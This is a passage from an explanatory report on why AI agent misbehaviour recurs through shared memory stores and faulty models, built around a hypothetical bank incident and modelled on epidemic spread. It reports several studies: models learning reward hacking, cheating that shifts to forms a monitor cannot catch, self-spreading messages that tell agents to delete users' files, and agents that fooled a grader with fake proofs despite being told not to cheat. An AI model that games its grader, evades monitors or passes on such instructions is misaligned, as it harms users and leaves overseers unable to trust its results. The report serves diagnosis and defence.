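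*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a similar process with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers first trained small models on answers from another model, which had cheated on some of them. They then used reinforcement learning with a score that the models could exploit, and separately measured whether the models had solved the problems. All the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were trained this way learned to exploit the score, except Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly ever cheated.

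The number of bad examples can be small. In one comparison, the researchers used 2,000 training examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. That is 100 to 400 examples, which 50 busy agents might log in a few days. But the cheating emerged during the reinforcement learning that followed, so the experiment does not show that training on bad logs alone is enough to cause it.

Reinforcement learning also creates a feedback loop, because the model learns from its own attempts. *SimHack* (2026) describes how to forecast when this loop will produce detectable cheating. It represents the model's behaviour as the chance of each kind of response to each training prompt. At every step, the simulation samples some responses and updates the chances, and the results on one prompt can change the later chances on others. The weights therefore act like the bank's shared store, since a shortcut rewarded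 on one prompt becomes more likely on others.

A supplier might try to remove the bad sessions before training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the researchers used a monitor that could recognise only some forms of cheating. When they filtered out or penalised the attempts it caught, the models still cheated, but almost always in ways the monitor could not detect. Filtering failed because the reward still favoured cheating. The bank's supplier would have the same problem if it deleted obvious disclosures from the logs but still rewarded whatever satisfied customers fastest.

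The researchers had better results when they confined the cheating to a removable part of the model. Before they removed this part, the model used one kind of cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and the undetectable forms were no more common than before training.

OpenAI's incident may include both conversions, since the company trained the July agents' model while the first board was in use.

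### A toy model of the loop

The following toy model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Time passes in rounds, and each agent completes one session per round.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Chance that an agent misbehaves when its context is clean |
| b | Chance that an agent adopts contaminated text it reads |
| c | Contaminated share of what agents read |
| w | Write-back: how strongly misbehaviour adds new contamination to the store |
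| d | Share of the contamination removed in each round |

An agent behaves well only if it avoids both its own fault and the influence of the store. The chance of avoiding the first is 1 − a, and the chance of avoiding the second is 1 − bc. The chance that it misbehaves in a session is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − bc).

The contaminated share in the next round is

c′ = (1 − d)c + wp(1 − c).

The first term is the old contamination that survives removal. The second is new contamination, which can only take the place of clean content.

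Suppose first that the agents' model has no fault of its own, so a = 0 and p = bc. While c is small, each round adds about wbc to the store and removes dc. Contamination grows if wb is larger than d, or in other words if

R = wb/d

is greater than 1. R is the average number of new contaminated notes that one such note produces before someone removes it, in a store that is otherwise clean. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases. When R is above 1, the contaminated share settles at 1 − 1/R, where additions and removals balance.

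With b = 0.6, w = 0.5 and d = 0.1, R is 3. Two thirds of what the agents read ends up contaminated, and they misbehave in 40% of sessions.

Now suppose a new model is half as likely to adopt bad notes, so b falls to 0.3. R then falls to 1.5, the contaminated share settles at one third, and agents misbehave in 10% of sessions. The bank has prevented three quarters of the harm, but the contamination still sustains itself.

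The patched agents would return to that level even after a nearly complete purge, though contamination would grow back more slowly than with the old model. If 1% of the content is still contaminated, contamination passes one third in round 23 with b = 0.6 but has reached only about 3% by then with b = 0.3, so the bank could easily believe it had solved the problem.

If the bank keeps the old model but raises d to 0.4, R is 0.75 and contamination slowly dies out. Starting from two thirds, the contaminated share is still about 9% after ten rounds. The bank has to keep removing notes at the higher rate, because a single purge lowers c but doesn't change d.

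### When the model also has a fault

R does not account for misbehavior that starts without the model reading anything harmful. Suppose a = 0.02 and the bank has purged its store completely. The chance that at least one of the 50 agents misbehaves in the first round is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If half of such cases lead to a harmful note, the chance that the store is contaminated again after one round is about 39%.

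The table compares the long-run results with and without this fault in the model.

| Settings | R | Contaminated share, a = 0 | Misbehaving sessions, a = 0 | Contaminated share, a = 0.02 | Misbehaving sessions, a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.6, d = 0.1 | 3 | 67% | 40% | 68% | 42% |
| b = 0.3, d = 0.1 | 1.5 | 33% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| b = 0.6, d = 0.4 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 6% |

In the bottom row, agents misbehave in about 6% of sessions, although the model's own fault would produce only 2%. About two thirds of the cases therefore happen only because an agent read a bad note. An investigator examining those cases one by one would blame the store. But repairing the model's fault would eventually end all of them, because bad notes die out on their own when R is below 1.

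In the top row, the same repair lowers the rate only from 42% to 40%. The model has the same fault in both rows, but the rows differ in how quickly the bank removes contamination. So knowing where the incident started is not enough to choose a remedy.

### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, agents read a typical sample of the store, but a search tool returns the closest matches. A single note could make up less than 1% of the bank's store and still come up for every locked account, so c would be close to 1 in the cases the note applies to.

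The equations also describe averages. When only one or two bad notes exist, contamination can die out by chance even if R is above 1. The equations treat all notes as equally harmful and b as fixed, although agents may give more weight to a policy document than to a colleague's remark. They leave out private memory, from which agent 4 could refill a purged store, and keep the value of a fixed, so they don't cover training on contaminated logs. They also leave out agents' responses to deletions, such as the backup copies agents made on the German wiki.

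In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to agents working together. They introduced one false claim and tracked how many agents relied on it. In their model, the claim spreads when βρ(A) exceeds δ, where β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one neighbour, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how strongly the communication network can amplify it.

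Across four ways of connecting the agents, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 in their main version, and δ was at most 0.025. The fitted curves mostly stayed within the uncertainty of the observations. These results suggest that agents rarely abandon an error without help, although a model with two adjustable numbers can fit many rising curves. δ also describes how agents behave during a task, so it is of little use for predicting what a deliberate clean-up would achieve.

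### Where an agent keeps a harmful message

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on adoption and write-back. The researchers used a language model to rewrite messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. Some messages told agents to do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files, and to pass the instruction on.

In one experiment, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one. The software then wiped the conversation, so the infected agent's message survived only if the second agent had saved it to a file. Each newly infected agent then met other clean agents. Most infected agents saved the message in an identity file, which the software adds to the system prompt in every session. The others saved it in ordinary files, which they had to open.

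| Where the infected agent kept the message | Next agent infected | Message not passed on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from write-back. Agents with the message in their identity file passed it on about 77% of the time, compared with about 32% for the others. When the message was passed on, the next agent adopted it roughly 71% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. However, the agents chose where to save the message, and those that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced by it to begin with.

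The researchers stopped the spread by adding a paragraph to the clean agents' identity files that warned them to be wary of self-spreading ideas. They then tried to defeat the warning by evolving more than 150 new messages against Claude Haiku 4.5, but none got past the first new agent.

The warning affected transmission and removal as well as adoption. A few warned agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the message on, so w was zero for them even though b was not. Others persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its identity file, which in effect raised d.

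The bank might benefit less from the warning, which is an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. Agent 17's note contains no such request. It spreads because agents routinely file a note on every case. The warning would also have to describe that kind of advice.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when the researchers put them in its identity file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do passed on fewer messages, often because they lost track of the messages while working.

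Some belief-spreading messages lost much of their original content as they travelled but kept spreading just as well. One message about American dominance turned into a discussion of the computers the agents ran on. The toy model would count both versions as contamination, although the later one might do less harm.

### When memory does not fade

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports near-perfect retention in 1,473 infected assistants over up to 15 time steps, so d was close to zero in private memory when nobody cleaned anything. If the same were true of a shared store, almost any amount of adoption and write-back would put R above 1.

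Clean assistants that read a contaminated file were also likely to adopt the goal, with the chance ranging from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Limited contact slowed the attack, since only 18 to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were contaminated, depending on the model.

In the larger simulations, assistants infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This number later fell below 1 as clean assistants became scarce. It counts assistants, whereas R in the toy model counts notes, so the two are not interchangeable. One assistant that infected 19 others considerably raised the highest average, which was for Kimi-K2.6.

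Individual cases differed widely from the averages. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. In one run, one of the original files caused no infections for 23 steps, then caused five more. In another, the first assistant to read a contaminated file resisted it, but three that read it later were infected. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections.

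These rates depended partly on the attacker's web service. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the service, the attack fully infected 21% of assistants and spread beyond the first assistant in 30% of runs. Write-back weakened as the attack spread, with the first infected assistants omitting the attack from 32% of the files they wrote and those infected later omitting it from about 65%. The main experiments used other models, so the lack of the service may not explain the whole difference in rates.

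Both studies used messages that researchers had designed to spread. An accidental note like agent 17's would probably be less persuasive, but the bank's own system saves and distributes it.

### Little sign of spread on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts from before 18 March 2026 and removed half of them, which belonged to a spam campaign. They then used keywords and an AI judge to narrow the rest to about 2,000 attempts to spread such messages, from about 400 authors.

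The clearest example is a request for agents to post in a particular forum and to copy the request into everything they wrote. Seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, made most of the posts. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. The request had reached new agents without spreading from them to others.

The toy model would show this with R below 1 and steady new contamination from outside. Counting posts alone would have made it look like an epidemic.

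One possible exception promoted a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after the main account slowed down, but people were also sharing it on the wider internet, so the agents' owners may have been responsible. The keyword search covered explicit requests to spread something and would have missed a harmful habit that agents copied without being asked. The study is therefore better evidence about deliberate attempts than about notes like the bank's.

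### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a shared tool, a model and a store worked together. Clark summarises the company's paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them not to cheat. The agents could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of successful proofs.

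After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one discovered that the automatic grader would accept fake proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used this flaw to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

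The platform added every accepted proof to the library automatically, so w was effectively 1 for fake proofs that passed. Agents that went to the library to learn from good work found the fakes and worked out the method, which later spread through private messages too. The agents could not remove a fake proof, so d was zero.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents |
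|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused or hesitated at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and tried to warn others or stop the cheating | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (about 37%) cheated. This rate is only a rough guide to b, because it includes the agent that found the flaw and perhaps others that found it independently. It was enough to keep the cheating going until there were no problems left to solve.

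Seeing fake proofs succeed changed what some agents believed about the rules. One reasoned that the threat to reject cheaters "now appears to be a bluff". Honest work also became less worthwhile. Each problem closed as soon as any agent submitted an accepted answer, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a fake one.

### What purging the library would have achieved

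If the researchers had stopped the run halfway through those 27 minutes, deleted every fake proof from the library and started the run again, agents that had not yet seen the method would no longer have found it there. Some of the 62% might have worked honestly for longer.

The delay would probably have been short. The Next Web reports that the first cheater had saved the method in its memory for future runs, and that other agents had copied it into their reference files. Any of them could have submitted another fake proof, which the grader would have accepted and the platform would have added to the library. In this report's terms, this would be a relapse in the first agent, then a reinfection through the library as others learned from its proof.

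Deleting the private files as well would still have left the flaw in the grader. The same behaviour appeared in independent runs, which suggests that agents could discover the flaw again without the old notes. Neither report says how often this happened or how long it took, so a cannot be estimated. But with 100 agents looking for solutions, even a small chance per agent could be enough for one of them to find the flaw again.

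Purging the fake proofs without keeping a copy would also have destroyed the evidence that some agents relied on when they investigated. One agent uncovered the fraud by examining the library, then warned three others. Another tested the method, confirmed that it worked, and reported the flaw without exploiting it. Their reports went to a feedback channel that nobody was watching during the run.

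Repairing the grader would have done more than purging the library, because the saved method is useless once the grader rejects it. But the repair would not have removed the reward for being first, or the lesson some agents had drawn about empty threats. The researchers argue against relying on such repairs, since agents can look for the next flaw faster than people can fix the last one. If agents found another flaw, the library would spread the method for exploiting it in the same way.

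## What the pattern of recurrence shows about the cause

When agent 4 gives out an account number again on Thursday, the bank can see what it couldn't on Monday, including how long the behaviour took to return, which agents it affected and what happened just before. The table lists what each kind of recurrence predicts and the main confounder for each sign, meaning another factor that could produce it.

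| Sign | Reinfection | Relapse | Re-emergence | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to return | Soon after an agent retrieves the shared item | Soon after an agent opens its old file or summary | When the trigger next occurs | How much relevant work the agents had |
| Onset | Staggered, as agents read and write | Scattered among agents with contaminated files | Simultaneous, if the trigger reaches all agents at once | Staged updates and launches |
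| First agents affected | Those that use the store most | Those that misbehaved before | Those that meet the trigger most often | Busy agents search more and meet more triggers |
| Agents never connected to the others | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected | Hidden connections |
| Wording | Often copied from the shared item | Often copied from the agent's own file | Often new | Agents paraphrase, and copies of one model write alike |
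| What comes just before | Retrieval of the item | Opening of the private file | A condition in the task | The task may cause the retrieval |

### How far to trust each sign

In the bank's case, the time before the disclosures return is easy to record but does little to distinguish contagion from a common cause. When a customer mentions a locked account, agents search for agent 17's note, but the same mention also triggers the fault in the model, so the disclosures resume at the next locked account with either cause. A long quiet period may also mean only that the agents were idle, as OpenAI's agents were for much of the time between the loss of their first message board and the start of the next.

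A shared environment can produce a staggered onset that looks like spread. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students who live in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. One gains weight quickly. The other takes the bus to a distant shop for months before giving in to fast food, and so seems to have caught the habit from the first. Launch schedules can have the same effect on agents. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined OpenAI's July message board when the company launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The bank should therefore measure each agent's onset from the time it started work or received the update.

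The order in which agents misbehave can help identify the source. Xie and colleagues found that errors spread fastest when one central agent relayed messages to the rest, and more slowly when agents communicated without one. If the problem is contagious, agents close to a central agent should misbehave first. But a busy agent searches the store more often and also meets more locked accounts, so the bank should compare agents with similar workloads but different access to the store.

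An agent that has never been connected to the others gives the best evidence about the cause, if it really was separate. When Wu and colleagues audited 14 ways of running agent tests, they found several possible links between supposedly independent runs. In one, two attempts at a task saved their results under different names but used the same workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. In another, agents might share accounts on a website, so something one agent left there could reach a later run. To test for a link, the researchers put a newly generated marker in one environment and tried to read it from another. The bank could run the same test before it relies on an isolated agent.

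Wording can mislead an investigator about whether one agent took a claim from another. Agents may paraphrase a note they follow, and copies of one model may answer the same request in nearly the same words without reading each other's notes. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim if the agent's conclusion would fail without that claim in its context. The investigator can establish this only by removing the claim and rerunning the agent, not by comparing texts.

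The events just before a disclosure do not make the cause any clearer, because the locked account prompts the search that finds the note. To separate the effect of the locked account from that of the note, the bank has to give an agent a locked account while hiding the note. Logs that agents can alter may also be unreliable.

### Why observation may not be enough

Sociologists have a similar problem explaining why friends behave alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because both like thrills, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Holding Joey back would tend to stop Ian only if Joey influences him,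 just as deleting notes helps only if agents follow them.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot generally separate influence from hidden similarity. Suppose a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Once we know that Ian and Joey are friends, we can use Joey's past behaviour to infer something about his trait, and therefore about Ian's. Joey's past behaviour will then help predict Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Collecting more observations of the same kind does not solve this problem, and neither does adjusting for Ian's past behaviour. Investigators need to measure the relevant part of the hidden trait or make strong assumptions about how the process works.

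At the bank, the hidden trait could be the kind of customer an agent receives. If the bank sends difficult cases to certain agents and has those agents share a folder, their disclosures will rise and fall together even when none of them reads it.

Some researchers tried to get around the problem by looking at one-way relationships. If agent 4 reads agent 17's notes but agent 17 never reads agent 4's, influence should run only from 17 to 4. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating 400 people who did not influence each other. About 77% of their 5,000 simulations still showed the difference between directions that researchers had taken as evidence of influence. Without a bias, the figure would have been about 50%.

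An approach by Elwert and Christakis adds a comparison person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but cannot influence him. If Ian resembles Joey more than he resembles this person, the extra resemblance is presumably due to influence. The bank could randomly assign its agents to two separate stores. If agent 4's disclosures matched those of agents on the other store as closely as those of agents on its own, sharing a store would not explain the match.

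#### Communities that grew alike without imitation

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent contagion among about 179,000 agents on Moltbook. In the 42 forums studied over 18 weeks, posts within a forum became more alike on average while the platform as a whole became more varied, which might suggest that agents were picking up each other's style.

But agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike. Newcomers tended to join forums that already matched their writing, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. The change came more from who joined and stayed than from agents changing how they wrote. According to Li and colleagues, these agents did not seem to have an explicit long-term memory, so the result may not hold for agents that keep notes.

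*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), another study of Moltbook, similarly cautions that a reply connects two posts without showing that one caused the mood of the other. Shuffling the recorded replies can test whether the pattern depends on who answered whom, but it does not change what any agent read.

#### A measure of contagion that found itself

*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how a measuring method can create the effect it is meant to detect. Liu's score compares how unevenly agents spread their answers across categories with how unevenly they do so in a baseline condition. Liu interprets a score above 1 as a sign that interaction amplifies the agents' biases.

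In a simulation, agents working with images scored about 1.40 and agents working with text scored about 0.84. One piece of the simulator's code shifted the agents' answers, but only for images. Liu switched that code off and reran the simulation with the same random seeds and all other settings unchanged. The image score fell to 0.87 and the text score did not change, so the apparent effect of working with images came from the code. With the code on, even agents that could not communicate scored about 1.5.

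Liu then audited the claims made with four versions of the score and classed three as unverified. One showed no significant difference from its baseline, another never had a proper baseline, and a third gave values of 0.00, 8.17 and 11.45 in different versions of an experiment. An earlier score of 3.3 with real models came from only five repetitions. With 15 repetitions and tighter controls, the score was close to 1.

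The one remaining positive result was a score of 1.72 for agents running GPT-4o-mini that exchanged information about real image files. But Liu did not test isolated agents on the same images, so the images alone may have produced the score. The bank needs this kind of control too, because a high disclosure rate among connected agents is hard to interpret without the rate among isolated ones.

### One isolated agent

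Investigators of software have an advantage over sociologists, who cannot harm one person to see how another responds. The bank can start a new copy of its agent with an empty memory and no access to the store, then give it a customer with a locked account.

Suppose the bank considers leftover text and a model-level trigger equally likely before this test. If the model has the trigger, the isolated agent will misbehave with a probability of 0.7. If the cause is leftover text, the probability is only 0.05, which allows for a hidden connection or a rare spontaneous mistake. The agent misbehaves. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the trigger is now

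(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.35 / 0.375 ≈ 0.93.

The result is strong evidence because it was 14 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, but the conclusion also depends on the initial probability. If the bank had given the trigger only a 10% chance beforehand, the same result would have raised it to about 61%.

The conclusion also depends on how well the agent was isolated. If the supposedly isolated agent could probably reach the notes, the chance of misbehaviour due to leftover text might be 35% instead of 5%. The probability of a trigger would then be about 67%, so the bank may gain more from checking the isolation than from repeating the test.

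Good behaviour would have been evidence against a trigger, but weaker evidence than bad behaviour is for one. The probability of a trigger would have fallen to 24% after one clean run and to about 9% after two, if the runs were independent.

The calculation assumes that only one of the explanations is true, but both can be. If an isolated agent discloses a number, the behaviour can arise without the store, but the store may still contain notes that would also cause it. The isolated agent still has the usual instructions and tools, so the bank should replace those one at a time before concluding that the weights are the cause.

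### Removing one document at a time

If the isolated agent behaves well, the bank still has to find the text responsible. Ahad and colleagues propose a procedure called Counterfactual Composition Testing, which removes stored documents and runs the agents again:

1. Run the agents three times with the full store. If fewer than two runs show the harm, stop, because there is no stable behaviour to explain.
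2. Rank the documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top document and run the agents three more times.
4. If fewer than two of these runs show the harm, name that document as the cause.
5. Otherwise, put it back and test the next document in the same way. If none of the removals ends the harm, report that the test has not isolated a cause.

The researchers tried this on 25 attacks and 14 benign cases. In one attack, the harm did not recur reliably enough to test. The procedure traced 21 of the other 24 attacks (87.5%) to the planted document and raised no false alarms in the benign cases. A forensic tool that assessed documents by their content traced none of the attacks.

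These figures may be somewhat optimistic. They come from the last of six rounds of testing, and the researchers changed the procedure and replaced one of the planted documents during testing. Two earlier rounds each produced a false alarm. The benign cases are also an easy test, because the procedure stops at step 1 if no harm occurs. A harder test would combine a faulty model with a clean store and check whether the procedure wrongly identified a document as the cause.

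That could happen when the harm is intermittent. Suppose agents misbehave in 60% of runs whatever the store contains. After an innocent document is removed, there is a 35% chance that at most one of three runs will show the harm, in which case the procedure would wrongly identify that document as the cause. If agents misbehave in 90% of runs, the chance is about 3% for each document tested. More runs per document would reduce the risk but increase the total, which is already up to 276 runs for a store of 91 documents.

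#### Three cases that did not stop

In three attacks, the harm continued after the researchers removed the planted document. All three involved gpt-oss-20b and health records, and the pattern appeared in all six rounds. The researchers say the model produced patient identifiers from clinical vocabulary that had built up over earlier sessions, and call this a property of the model.

Their explanation allows for two possible causes, which call for different remedies. If the model needs the accumulated vocabulary to produce the behaviour, the cause is at least partly in the store, and removing the agents' saved reports might end the behaviour. If the model would include the identifiers without those reports, the cause is in the model. Running the same model with an empty store would help distinguish the two, but the researchers do not report doing this for these cases.

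The procedure would also struggle with the bank's 30 notes. Each gives the same advice, so removing any one leaves 29 others and the disclosures continue. The bank might take the failure to find a single responsible note as evidence against the model. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attacks spread over several documents, and suggest testing combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added document, so the bank would do better to start by removing all the suspected notes together.

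### Four combinations of model and store

The most decisive experiment varies the model and the store separately. The bank runs the old and repaired models on the same customer requests, each with the old store and with a cleaned one. It can then see what each repair does alone and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

For this, the bank needs frozen copies of the exact old model, the repaired model, the store as it was during the incident, and a cleaned store that still contains the harmless notes. Every run should start from a fresh copy, or the first disclosure could add a new note to the cleaned store. Private memories should be empty throughout. To test for relapse, the bank can repeat the four combinations with the old private memories restored.

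The agents should also find the old notes through a search, as they usually would. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents took prohibited actions 5 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the actions as half-finished work than when they received the same request directly. Pasting a note into the customer's message could therefore give a different result from leaving it in the store for the agents to find.

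The table gives invented disclosure rates for four possible causes.

| Model and store | Notes alone | Model alone | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old store | 60% | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| Repaired model, old store | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Old model, cleaned store | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Repaired model, cleaned store | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Main effect of repairing the model** | 0 points | 60 points | 42 points | 30 points |
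| **Main effect of cleaning the store** | 60 points | 0 points | 42 points | 30 points |
| **Interaction** | 0 points | 0 points | −36 points | +60 points |

The main effect of a repair is how much it reduces the behaviour, averaged over the repaired and unrepaired states of the other part. If the notes alone are responsible, cleaning the store removes the behaviour with either model, and repairing the model has no effect. If the fault is in the model alone, only repairing the model removes the behaviour.

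The interaction is how much repairing the model lowers the rate with the old store, minus how much it lowers the rate with the cleaned store. In the column where either cause is enough, these reductions are 24 and 60 points, so the interaction is −36. It is negative because repairing one fault helps less while the other remains.

A positive interaction means the faults cause more misbehavior together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, the update may have made the model more likely to follow written advice without making it disclose numbers unprompted. The unrepaired model then misbehaves only when it reads the notes, and the repaired model ignores them. The main effects alone would not reveal the difference, because the two repairs appear equally useful in both of these columns.

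If disclosures continue at the original rate in all four combinations, the cause is probably something they share, such as an instruction, a tool or the task. Alternatively, the repair and the clean-up may both have failed.

Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a main effect. In the column where either cause is enough, 100 runs of each combination give a standard error (a measure of the variation due to chance) of about 8 points for the interaction and 4 for each main effect. That is precise enough for the rates in the table but not for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 chats. For a rare trigger, the bank has to choose requests likely to set it off.

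No study among those described so far has run this full experiment on a misdiagnosed incident.

### When a remedy seems to work

Responders may skip these tests if the first remedy works and take its success as proof of the cause, but a remedy may act at a later step than the cause. For example, OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins suppressed a habit that came from training rewards, not from a missing instruction.

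The remedy may also change more than one thing. When the bank goes back to the old model, it probably restarts every agent, which clears their current contexts. If it moves the agents to new servers, it may also lose a cache of old notes. The disclosures then stop because of a change that nobody recorded as part of the repair.

Timing can also make a useless remedy look effective. Responders usually act when a problem is at its worst, and an unusually bad day is often followed by a better one whatever they do.

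The bank can calculate how strongly a quiet Wednesday supports a model fault. Suppose a model fault and contaminated notes are equally likely, the rollback would fully fix a model fault but do nothing about contaminated notes, and agents that read the notes always follow them. Wednesday would then be certain to be quiet if the model was at fault. If the notes were contaminated, the probability of a quiet Wednesday would be about 0.61, the chance, given earlier, that no customer mentions a locked account. A quiet Wednesday therefore raises the probability of a model fault only from 50% to about 62%.

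A quiet week would raise the probability to 97%, but only if the rollback changed nothing except the model. If the bank had also lost the notes during the rollback, a quiet week would be equally likely with either cause and so would not help the bank distinguish between them.

### How little a clean test shows

Suppose the bank runs the repaired agent through 300 test chats and finds no disclosures. The true disclosure rate might still be close to 1%. If the chats are independent and each has a probability p of a disclosure, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean chats.

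An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the test 22% of the time, since 0.995^300 is about 0.22. At 500 chats a day, that agent would disclose two or three numbers daily. To reduce its chance of passing to 5%, the bank would need about 600 clean runs. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The same arithmetic applies to the published experiments. Wu and colleagues gave each model 20 normal tasks, so even a model with no violations could have a true violation rate of up to about 14%. They say that such a small baseline cannot measure rare failures. Ahad and colleagues' removal procedure raised no false alarms in 14 benign cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

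A test can be much stronger if the bank knows what to look for. Locked accounts are so rare that a sample of 300 ordinary chats would include none of them 74% of the time. If all 300 test customers had locked accounts, a model that disclosed numbers in just 2% of such cases would pass less than 1% of the time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but copies of one model often succeed or fail together. Ogburn explains how to convert related observations into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about an average. If every pair of n runs has the same correlation r, it is

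n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of only 0.05, 300 runs give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean runs would then be roughly 15% instead of 1%. The bank can reduce the correlation by varying the customers, the wording and the order of events, so 300 different chats are a better test than ten chats repeated 30 times.

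## Why responders repair model and memory together, and what it costs

Finding out whether a faulty model or contaminated notes caused the disclosures can take hundreds of test runs, and customers are waiting for the bank's agents to come back. The bank can instead apply a combined remedy, which repairs the model and the memory together without first identifying the cause. On Tuesday it restores the model it used before Sunday's update, deletes the 30 notes from the shared store and clears all 50 private memories.

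### The argument, premise by premise

#### The cause is uncertain

On Tuesday the bank has little more than Monday's logs, which either cause could have produced. Responders to ordinary break-ins face similar uncertainty. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers intrusions in which responders do not fully know a highly sophisticated attacker's methods. They may then have to replace the hardware of every compromised system, including parts that might be sound.

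But responders who are uncertain about the cause may need to run a test before a bigger repair. The isolated-agent test described earlier takes minutes, while a model rollback can take a day. Whatever its result, the test can't rule out a contaminated memory store, because the isolated agent never reads the store. The test can therefore save the bank from repairing the model, but not from purging the store.

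#### Both causes may be present

An incident that starts with one cause can soon have two, because a faulty model can leave notes that mislead a sound one. The longer the agents run, the more likely the bank is to have both problems.

Repairing the model alone may eventually be enough, however. In the threshold model described earlier, bad notes die out without a separate repair if the bank removes them faster than agents replace them. To rely on this, the bank would have to know its removal rate and accept more disclosures while the notes disappeared.

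#### Each remedy alone leaves a route back

The behaviour can return after a rollback, because the notes are still in the store, or after a purge, because the fault is still in the model. But the restored model might ignore the notes, and the trigger for the fault might never occur again. This is a reason to estimate the chance of recurrence instead of assuming it is certain.

Repairing the model and memory together relies on the same premise, because it does not correct a faulty instruction, tool or task. The bank should therefore also compare these with their last known good versions, which usually takes much less work than either repair.

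#### A recurrence costs more than the extra repair

This premise is plausible for account numbers, because each disclosure exposes a customer to fraud, and a second incident does more damage after the bank has announced a fix for the first. It is much weaker for OpenAI's goblins, because an odd metaphor harms almost nobody. The extra repair may also do more harm than it seems to, since it can destroy useful memories and bring back old faults in the model.

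### A worked decision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank believes there is a 50% chance that only the store is at fault, a 30% chance that only the model is, and a 20% chance that both are. Purging the store costs 10 units, repairing the model costs 20, and a recurrence costs 100. Either remedy alone works if it matches the only fault; otherwise the behaviour returns. The combined remedy still fails 5% of the time.

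| Remedy | Cost of repair | Chance of recurrence | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repair alone | 20 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 20 + 70 = 90 |
| Purge alone | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Both | 30 | 0.05 | 30 + 5 = 35 |

The combined remedy is cheapest here, but that depends on the cost of a recurrence, L. The purge alone costs 10 + 0.5L and the combined remedy costs 30 + 0.05L, so the purge alone is cheaper when L is below about 44. When L is below 20, putting up with the behaviour is cheaper than either.

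The bank could also purge the store first and repair the model only if the disclosures return. Half the time they would return, and the bank would pay 100 for the recurrence and another 30 to repair both the model and the store, because the faulty model would have refilled the store. The expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 130 = 75, more than twice the cost of repairing both at once.

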